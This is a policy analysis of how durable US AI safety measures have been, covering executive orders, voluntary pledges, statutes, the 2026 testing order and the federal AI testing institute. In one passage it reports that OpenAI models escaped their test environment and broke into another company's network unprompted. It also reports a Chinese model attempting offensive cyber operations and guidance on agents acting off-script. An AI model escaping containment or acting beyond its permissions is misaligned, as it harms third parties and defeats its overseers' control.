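# How durable executive orders, voluntary pledges and statutes have been as AI safety instruments

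## Executive orders, pledges and statutes, and how each can be undone

Since 2023, governments and companies have used executive orders, agency rules, statutes and voluntary pledges to try to reduce the risk of severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. These instruments differ in how quickly they can be adopted and how easily they can be undone.

A US executive order on AI has been revoked, while a California AI statute still stands. President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. California's governor signed the statute, SB 53, which requires companies training frontier models to publish their plans for handling severe risks, on 29 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models and Whistleblower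 Protections*. In October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, listed SB 53 beside newer laws in New York and Illinois.

This comparison is limited because the California law will not have lasted as long as the order's 448 days until 21 December 2026, and the governor who signed it is still in office. An opponent revoked the order as soon as he had the power to do so. The federal government has been hostile to California's law, but so far the law's opponents have not held power in the state government.

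### The four instruments

An executive order is a written direction from the US president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for Congress's research staff, explains that no statute grants a general power to issue one. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on powers that Congress has delegated. A president therefore usually needs an existing statute to impose duties on private companies.

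An agency rule is a binding regulation that an agency issues under a statute, usually after public notice and comment. In guidance, an agency explains how it reads the law without creating new duties. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it normally takes another law to repeal or amend it. A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a company that includes no penalty for breaking it.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | What it rests on | Who can enforce it | Who can end it |
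|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Article II, or power that Congress delegated | The president, through control of the agencies | Any sitting president; Congress, unless the power is the president's alone; the courts |
| Agency rule | A federal agency | A statute | The agency | The agency, by a new rule; Congress; the courts |
| Statute | Congress or a state legislature, normally with the president's or governor's signature | The legislature's constitutional power | Whoever the statute names | The same legislature; the courts; for a state law, also Congress |
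| Voluntary pledge | A company | The company's word | Nobody directly, though customers, staff and reporters can complain | The company |

The same measure can appear in an executive order, a pledge or a statute. For example, a company may publish a safety framework (its plan for finding and handling severe risks from its models) because it promised to or because a statute requires it. Under California's SB 53, the state attorney general can sue a frontier developer that fails to publish or update its framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

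### The routes of undoing

Richards writes that a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing a new one, "without delay" and without consulting the other branches. The exception is an order whose terms Congress has codified, or written into statute. Congress codified a set of sanctions on Russia, so a president who wants to lift them now has to follow the statute's procedure.

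One minor labour policy shows how routinely presidents revoke executive orders. As the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) recounts, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors in April 1992 to tell workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed it again in January 2009, each within a month of taking office. Transition teams can draft such orders before inauguration, so a new president can revoke a predecessor's order immediately.

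Executive orders don't expire when the president who issued them leaves office, and one that nobody objects to can last a very long time. A 1912 order creating a naval petroleum reserve stayed in force until Congress revoked it in 2005. Revoking an order doesn't automatically undo the rules agencies wrote to carry it out. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking, he also had to instruct agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines they had written under those orders.

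Repealing a final agency rule is slower, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies act, treats repeal as rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal to repeal, takes comments, answers the significant ones and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The repeal then normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 for a major rule (roughly, one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more).

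When opponents sue over a rescission, courts expect the agency to explain why it changed course and to show that the new policy fits the statute and rests on good reasons, according to Bowers and Sheffner (2021) in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. The agency must also address earlier factual findings that point the other way and the interests of people who relied on the old rule. Delaying a published rule's start date generally requires the same procedure as rescinding it, because courts treat the delay as an amendment.

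Estimates of how long rulemaking takes vary widely. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), GAO, Congress's audit office, found an average of about four years across 16 rules, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days, from first official notice to final publication, for 361 major rules issued between 2005 and 2014. The estimates differ partly because a few decade-long rulemakings raise an average but barely move a median. GAO also drew mostly on health, safety and environmental regulators, and even in the Cato data the Environmental Protection Agency's air office typically took two and a half years. For a safety rule, one to four years, not counting litigation, seems a fair guess. Both figures describe rulemaking in general, so repeals alone could be faster or slower.

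Agencies have some shortcuts. A new administration can stop a rule that has not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and it can usually rescind guidance without taking comments. An agency can also skip notice and comment when it finds "good cause", for instance in an emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) covers 1,177 major rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies issued 116 of them as interim final rules with no prior proposal, and cited good cause for 82.

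That count stops just before the White House tried to widen the exception. In April 2025, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* told agencies to rely on good cause when repealing "facially unlawful" rules. Critics replied that courts read the exception narrowly and mostly keep it for matters such as urgent threats to health or safety, as in Bloomberg Tax's *Loper Bright Doesn’t Allow Abuse of the ‘Good Cause’ Exception*.

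The Congressional Review Act of 1996 (CRA) gives Congress a faster way to overturn a recent rule. Agencies must send each new rule to Congress, and for 60 legislative days afterwards members can introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. The resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate (The Regulatory Review, *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, 2026), whereas an ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Once the president signs the resolution, the law treats the rule as if it had never taken effect, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless Congress authorises it. The Act also bars courts from reviewing what Congress does under it.

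Presidents have little reason to sign resolutions overturning their own agencies' rules, so the CRA is mostly useful to a new president whose party also controls Congress. A look-back provision extends the window to cover the outgoing administration's last months. For the Congress that convened in January 2025, that meant rules submitted from 16 August 2024 onwards, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Agencies had finished many of the Biden administration's highest-priority rules in spring 2024, so those rules fell outside the window. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, counts one use of the Act before 2017, then 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. Each resolution overturns one whole rule, so Congress cannot use the Act to remove only part of a rule.

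Amending or repealing a statute requires passing another bill through the legislature. SB 53 took 265 days from its first recorded step, on 7 January 2025, to the governor's signature, and its duties began on 1 January 2026. A repeal would have to pass both chambers and go to the governor too. That could take less time if a majority is determined, or might never happen if the legislature is divided. Some statutes also have a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so opponents don't need to pass a repeal.

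Congress can avoid the formal procedures by forbidding an agency to spend money on a rule or an order. The rule stays legally in effect even if the agency can no longer pay anyone to enforce it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) points out. Such a ban normally lapses with the fiscal year, so Congress has to keep renewing it. Between 1997 and 2009, for example, spending laws repeatedly barred money for the legal examining unit provided for in an order that Franklin Roosevelt issued in 1943.

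The executive branch can get a similar result by leaving posts empty. This is especially damaging to a body such as a government testing institute. Companies have no legal duty to it that would outlast its staff, so very little is left once the people and the budget are gone.

Declining to enforce a statute is easier still. The official responsible for bringing cases can stop at any time, and a successor can resume just as abruptly. A California attorney general who disliked SB 53 could leave its reporting duties largely unenforced. The protections against retaliation would still work, because the statute lets whistleblowers bring their own lawsuits.

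A court can strike down an order, a rule or a statute, but only after someone with a legal stake sues. Trump's January 2017 order against "sanctuary" cities, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement, threatened them with the loss of federal grants. A federal appeals court held the order unconstitutional in 2018, because Congress controls spending and had not delegated the power to add such conditions. That challenge took between one and two years, and an appeal to the Supreme Court can add more. Courts can also keep a rule in force by voiding its repeal.

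State laws can also be preempted, or displaced by federal law, which can leave a state statute on the books but unenforceable. Floor preemption displaces only state laws weaker than the federal one. Congress can preempt state laws most clearly by passing a statute, which takes as long as any other federal bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main federal moves against state AI laws in the year to November 2026 were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement. None was a statute, and their legal force is in dispute.

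A company can change or withdraw a voluntary pledge in an afternoon by posting a new version or taking the old one down. It needs nobody's consent and doesn't have to give notice unless it has committed to do so. The main deterrent is embarrassment. A regulator might also argue that a broken promise deceived customers, but it would have to prove that as a separate legal claim.

### Reversal, dilution, postponement and revival

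Suppose a state passes a law requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents within three days, starting next January, with fines of up to $1 million. If the legislature moves the start date back a year before then, that is a postponement. The duty is unchanged, but no company has had to report anything yet. If the legislature next cuts the maximum fine to $10,000 and limits the duty to incidents in which someone dies, that is a dilution. If a new majority repeals the law two years later, that is a reversal. If a later majority reenacts the three-day duty, or the governor writes it into state purchasing contracts, that is a revival.

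Postponement is strictly a form of dilution that changes only the date. It has its own name here because a law is probably weakest during its lead-in period, the time between its adoption and the date its duties begin. Companies that expect to bear its costs have good reason to lobby against it then, and few have yet built the compliance teams that might make them indifferent to whether it survives.

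The routes also differ in how easily a policy can be restored. A president can revive a revoked order by signing a new one. An agency whose rule was disapproved under the CRA cannot reissue it in similar form without permission from Congress, so a quick disapproval can block a policy for decades.

### Formal survival and the three questions

An instrument's legal status is easy to check but often a misleading guide to its practical effect. In his first week in office, Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, but the facility was still open when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the episode in July 2024. A list of laws in force also doesn't show whether a rule has an enforcement budget or whether the attorney general responsible for a statute ever sues under it.

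Parts of a revoked order may also survive in agency habits, a contract clause, or a state law that copied its wording. Durability therefore means how much of an instrument's content remains in effect after its political opponents have had the power to undo it.

Three questions apply to every case.

1. How fast was it adopted? The clock runs from the first public text, or the first formal step, to signature or publication. For pledges it often cannot be read at all, since companies negotiate in private.
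2. Who then tried to undo it, and by which route? An instrument that no powerful opponent has attacked is untested, and a long life under friendly governments is weak evidence of strength. A failed attack is much better evidence.
3. What still operates? The answer lies in things people can observe, such as reports filed, staff employed, money spent and cases brought. Where those records are missing, the most anyone can establish is that the text survives.

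## The 2023 executive order on AI and its partial return in 2026

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in 2023 and Trump revoked on his return to office, was the US government's first attempt to require frontier developers to share safety information. A little over sixteen months after revoking it, Trump signed an order that gave federal agencies a role in testing frontier models before release, but only if the developer agrees.

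### What the 2023 order required

Biden based the order's reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", its term for a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security.

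Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which are needed to run it), how they secured those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any testing they had done on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

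The reporting section required companies only to disclose information. It didn't oblige them to run any particular test, and it gave Commerce no power to hold back a release.

The Commerce Department was to define which models companies had to report. Until it did, the order set the threshold by training compute, at 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations in October 2023, so the requirement at first applied to companies planning the next generation of models. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster running at that peak would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

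Biden also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Those rules relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

Most of the order consisted of instructions to agencies. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model's outputs could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to study how AI could help people make such weapons and to recommend ways to regulate the training and release of risky models. The White House science office was to write screening standards for companies that sell synthetic DNA.

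### What agencies had done by January 2025

Agencies finished most of the order's paperwork on time. On the order's first anniversary, the Biden White House's own count was more than 100 completed actions, many of them reports, plans and pilot projects. The White House science office published its DNA screening framework in April 2024. Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST, but the institute's guidance on the misuse of foundation models was still a draft when Biden left office.

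The reporting duty was only partly implemented. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to compel reports, and the department ran a pilot survey of developers that year. Commerce didn't publish the answers, so outsiders can't tell how many companies replied or whether the replies changed any decision. Commerce proposed the cloud rule in January 2024 but didn't propose a permanent reporting rule until September, and neither was final when Trump took office.

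### Revocation and review

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Companies and agencies therefore had about six months' notice that the order might be repealed.

Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders at once. CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the notes to the US Code, lists the revocation at section 2(ggg), which makes it the 59th item. Trump did not have to make an argument about AI, and no agency had to study what would be lost.

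Three days later, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, which dealt with what agencies had already done under the 2023 order. Section 5 (Federal Register, 2025) required three White House officials to review all the resulting policies, directives, regulations and orders and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, as far as the law allowed.

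Where repealing a rule would take time, agencies had to grant every available exemption until they finished. This clause gets round the slow repeal procedure, because an agency can remove a duty's effect by exempting everyone from it, even if the text stays on the books for another two years.

The officials were looking for conflict with the new policy, so a measure from Biden's order could survive if they found none. Section 5 also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two memos on the government's own use of AI. Order 14179 has had influence beyond this clean-up, and Trump cited it again in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

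### The reporting rule, the federal-use memos and the chip rule

In September 2024, 317 days after Biden signed the order, Commerce proposed a rule requiring developers above the compute threshold to report every quarter. That left 131 days before Trump's inauguration. To finish the rule by then, Commerce would have had to work about three times as fast as the median in the Cato Institute's data.

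Commerce's rule lapsed almost entirely because it was still a proposal. A proposed rule binds nobody, so the new administration could drop it without publishing reasons or defending itself in court. Finishing the rule in late 2024 might not have saved it, because it would have fallen within the look-back window of the Congressional Review Act (CRA), which lets a new Congress overturn recent rules. To avoid that window, Commerce would have had to issue the final rule within about 290 days of the order, which is earlier than it published even the proposal.

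The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could direct the Commerce Department to collect the same reports again if Congress keeps the Act's information-gathering power in force.

OMB's memo M-24-10, from March 2024, required federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI, and apply minimum safeguards where a system could affect people's safety or rights. A second memo, M-24-18, covered AI purchasing. OMB replaced both on 3 April 2025, about ten days after its deadline. The new memos kept the chief AI officers and the lists. They also kept testing and impact assessments for a single category of "high-impact" uses, but cut much of the Biden-era language on equity.

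OMB could rewrite the memos quickly because it can replace guidance without taking public comments. Their legal form explains less well why the content survived. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, so OMB could not withdraw the memos without replacing them. But Trump had also ordered agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020, near the end of his first term. Some of what survived was his own policy, which he probably would have kept even without a statute. The memos govern how agencies use AI, so their survival does little to constrain frontier developers.

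In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which restricted exports of advanced AI chips. The rule sorted countries into tiers, with few limits on close allies, caps on most countries, and a continued bar on China and other arms-embargoed countries. It also put export controls on the weights of the most capable closed models. The Commerce Department issued the rule under export-control law, and it did not depend on the 2023 order. Nvidia, the main supplier of the chips, immediately criticized it.

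Most of the rule's duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Commerce therefore abandoned a published, binding rule sooner than the OMB memos would have lapsed if Trump had ignored them.

Agency rules are supposed to be hard to repeal, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made this one easy to drop. The act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the notice-and-comment procedure and ordinary court review of an agency's reasons. The same exemption had let the Biden administration issue the sweeping rule in its last days. The lead-in period also made the repeal easier, since most exporters had not yet had to comply. Because Commerce withdrew the rule itself, it can still write a similar one, which a disapproval under the Congressional Review Act would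 have prevented.

### The draft Trump pulled in May 2026

For more than a year after the revocation, federal testing of frontier models depended on agreements between the companies and Commerce's testing centre, the renamed AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At first it gave only selected partners access, so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House began preparing an order on AI and cybersecurity.

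Trump was due to sign his AI executive order on 21 May and had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the Oval Office. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president to object. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios (2026, *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*).

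Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review would slow them down against China, and that a voluntary scheme would one day become mandatory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of the American lead. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relayed a more mundane explanation from Politico, which reported that some top chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send deputies. Most of these accounts rely on anonymous sources, so it is hard to judge how much each reason mattered.

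The industry and the right were each split. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary vetting. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative figures had urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

Trump signed the order twelve days later, on 2 June, as Executive Order 14409. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text nearly identical to the leaked draft, and a comparison of the two supports this. The draft already included the clause barring mandatory licensing. The only substantive change cut the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to up to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer window would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

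That complaint had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that a company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't. They also doubted that the testing centre had enough staff to keep up, given that companies had recently released six models in three months. Still, the window was voluntary, and the lobbying shortened it by two-thirds.

### The two orders line by line

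The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns the government's own defences, including a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate finding and patching software flaws. Section 3 deals with frontier models.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, helps build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under the order, the 30-day period ends with the release to partners,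 which can come before the public launch, although press reports often describe the period as running up to that launch.

| Matter | 2023 order (14110) | 2026 order (14409) |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Training compute above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data, until Commerce set its own test | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security of weights and red-team results | Access to the model itself |
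| Compulsion | Commerce must require it, under the Defense Production Act | None |
| When | Continuously, from the planning of a training run | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Risks in view | Biological weapons, cyberattack, influence, self-replication | Cyberattack |
| Computing clusters | Owners report location and capacity | No duty |
| Foreign cloud customers | Commerce must propose reporting rules | No duty |
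| Agencies in charge | Commerce, with test guidance from NIST | Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency; NIST in a consulting role |
| Licensing | No licence, but a report on ways to regulate models with weapons risks | A clause denying any authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits |

The 2026 order drops every duty the 2023 order placed on developers and all but one of the risks it covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

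The later order goes further than the 2023 order in one respect, which is that it provides for the government to test models itself. A developer's report covers what the developer chose to test and how it described the results, whereas a government tester with access to the model can look for things the developer missed. The 2023 order never required such access, although two companies had agreed to give it to NIST. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) made a similar point, noting that the later order was voluntary in form but set up classified benchmarks and a government-run review window before release.

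### How agencies have carried out the 2026 order

Ten days after the signing, Commerce showed that it could stop a release without the order. On 12 June it used export-control powers to direct Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It cited an undisclosed security concern. Five Democratic senators described the episode in a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce allowed some trusted partners back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

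Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had requested the limited release. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, according to reporting cited by the Center for American Progress. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that the White House was also pressing Meta in late June to submit its models for review.

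The order set a 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. A White House official said it was "complete by the deadline" but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and sent edits in late July. On 4 August, officials went through the finished version with invited companies. Three people familiar with the talks told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

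Officials had also told the Commerce Department's testing centre to pause public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

The secrecy drew several objections. The senators asked for the standards, the legal authorities and an appeal process, and called for a statutory framework. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria or who the trusted partners were. In September more than two dozen groups from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

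The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) makes the narrower criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes outside assessors from federally funded research centres.

Funding is another weakness of the order, which relies on existing appropriations. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

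The secrecy makes the order's durability hard to measure. Companies hold the framework and the NSA holds the benchmark, so outsiders can't count the models developers have submitted or compare this year's terms with next year's. If officials relaxed the threshold, outsiders might not notice. The order also hasn't yet been tested under a president who opposes it, and the next president could revoke it as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

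### Did visible risk revive the policy?

The order's timing and content both support the idea that the Mythos announcement prompted it. Trump had been in office for more than fourteen months without signing an order on pre-release testing when Mythos was announced, and he signed one within about two months. The order covers cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos had made concrete, and leaves out the biological risks that were prominent in 2023.

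But the danger was just as visible on 21 May, when Trump pulled the draft after a few phone calls. By 2 June the length of the window had changed, and the politics had possibly changed too. Frazier and Rozenshtein had noted the pressure from Trump's own supporters and his falling poll numbers, and suggested that he might try a more populist line on AI.

In July, according to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without being instructed to. If visible risk were enough to strengthen the order, the White House might have widened it to cover models acting outside human control, or made some of it compulsory. Instead, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord in September based on what he called "self-policing". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility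 Accord* (2026) describes this as apparently a move in the other direction. The accord does address models that gain unintended access to systems, so the incident may have influenced what the policy covers without making it more binding.

On this evidence, a visible danger probably put federal testing back on the agenda, while the president's dislike of regulation and his access to a few executives set the terms. This is only one case, and nobody can know whether federal testing would have returned in 2026 without Mythos.

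### Did only the weakest form return?

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that Trump's 2026 executive order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Judged by its text, the criticism is fair, because companies can ignore the order without breaking any rule.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank hostile to the administration, argues that the export controls on Anthropic, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework amount to licensing in practice, and that Biden's requirements on AI and cloud companies were small by comparison. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank on the right, shares its suspicion and called the order a win for "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'".

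The critics are right that a company deciding whether to volunteer in July 2026 had to think about what had happened to Anthropic in June. It's less clear that the order caused this. The licensing bar covers only what section 3 of the order authorises, so it didn't limit Commerce's powers under export-control law. Those powers existed before the order and would remain if a later president revoked it. Commerce had used them to issue and withdraw the AI Diffusion rule within four months, and in June 2026 it used them to shut two models down and let them back within eighteen days.

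The 2023 order came back in 2026 in its weakest form. The government's strongest action against a frontier model that year used powers that Congress had delegated before either order and had not written with AI safety in mind. No published standard governs when officials will use those powers on a model, so companies can't plan for their use and safety advocates can't count on the Commerce Department to act the next time.

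## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Commerce Department already had an office for testing frontier models when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. The office seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic switched it off, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. The results seem to have had little influence on officials' decisions.

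The US AI Safety Institute opened in 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It has outlived the executive order that led to it by almost two years but has lost much of its visibility and perhaps some of its independence.

### An office without a statute

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). It put the institute inside NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. Biden's 2023 executive order told NIST to write guidance on testing but didn't mention an institute, and Congress passed no law to create one.

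The institute survived Trump's first day in office partly because the executive order he revoked that day had not created it. Revoking the order cancelled instructions to agencies, but the institute's staff worked for NIST and were paid from NIST's budget. Trump's officials could still have closed it at any point in 2025, with no more formality than Commerce had needed to open it.

The new administration seems to have kept the office because it wanted someone to compare Chinese models with American ones and a single federal contact for AI companies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the office into law, as saying that it had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. Companies also had reasons to like the office, since it offered free expert testing and couldn't fine them.

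### What the testing agreements provided

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allowed the office to test models before public release, assess them again afterward, and do joint research with the developers.

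Developers often gave testers versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This let testers find out what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, which is hard to learn when the model refuses dangerous requests. Staff from other agencies could join the tests, and the agreements allowed for work in classified settings.

By NIST's count, the office had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Outsiders can't check that count because most of the results are private.

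The agreements were voluntary pledges with the government as the other party. NIST said they were for sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", so a developer could receive a worrying result and release the model anyway. The government could also change the terms. In May 2026, NIST announced that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directions and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

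### The 2025 renaming and the flat budget

Lutnick announced the change of name in June 2025, complaining about censorship and regulation and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, but its priorities did change. Lutnick wanted it to help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure by national security standards. The AI Action Plan added an instruction to examine Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the findings where appropriate.

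The change diluted the safety mission, but less than the new name suggests, because testing for dangerous capabilities continued. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) treated the May 2026 agreements as a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

Funding constrained the office more consistently. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The flat budget was a cut after inflation, and a larger cut relative to the workload, because companies were releasing more models and the models took more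 effort to test.

### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but replaced him within days. The department's official choice was Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided on someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

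Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days into his tenure, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The company had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared it a supply-chain risk. Burns's replacement is well documented, and the reported motive is plausible given that dispute, but Commerce hasn't confirmed the motive.

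Fall led the centre for about three months. Commerce confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as the centre's acting director. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration gave no reason. It also reported that the White House had left the centre off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, although Commerce was on the list.

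Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick in August to justify the ousting of both directors (Khanna 2026). The department has confirmed Fall's resignation, but not that it was forced.

### A deleted page and a partial silence

NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, but six days later the page was gone. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link first produced an error message and then sent readers to the centre's own website. Reuters confirmed the deletion by checking the site, but the reason is unknown, and neither Commerce nor the White House immediately replied to questions. Ten days after the deletion, Trump pulled his draft order on frontier testing, though it is unclear whether the two events are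 related. There is no sign that Commerce cancelled the agreements themselves.

The evidence for the halt to published assessments in June is weaker. The main accounts are articles in the Wall Street Journal and Transformer, and Khanna's letter relied on both. Commerce hasn't released any instruction to halt publication.

The centre also continued to publish some work. In July it and its British counterpart released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Khanna's letter quotes their finding that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On 16 October the centre, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Later that month Scale AI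 published a test of chemistry risks, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as the first from Scale's partnership with the centre.

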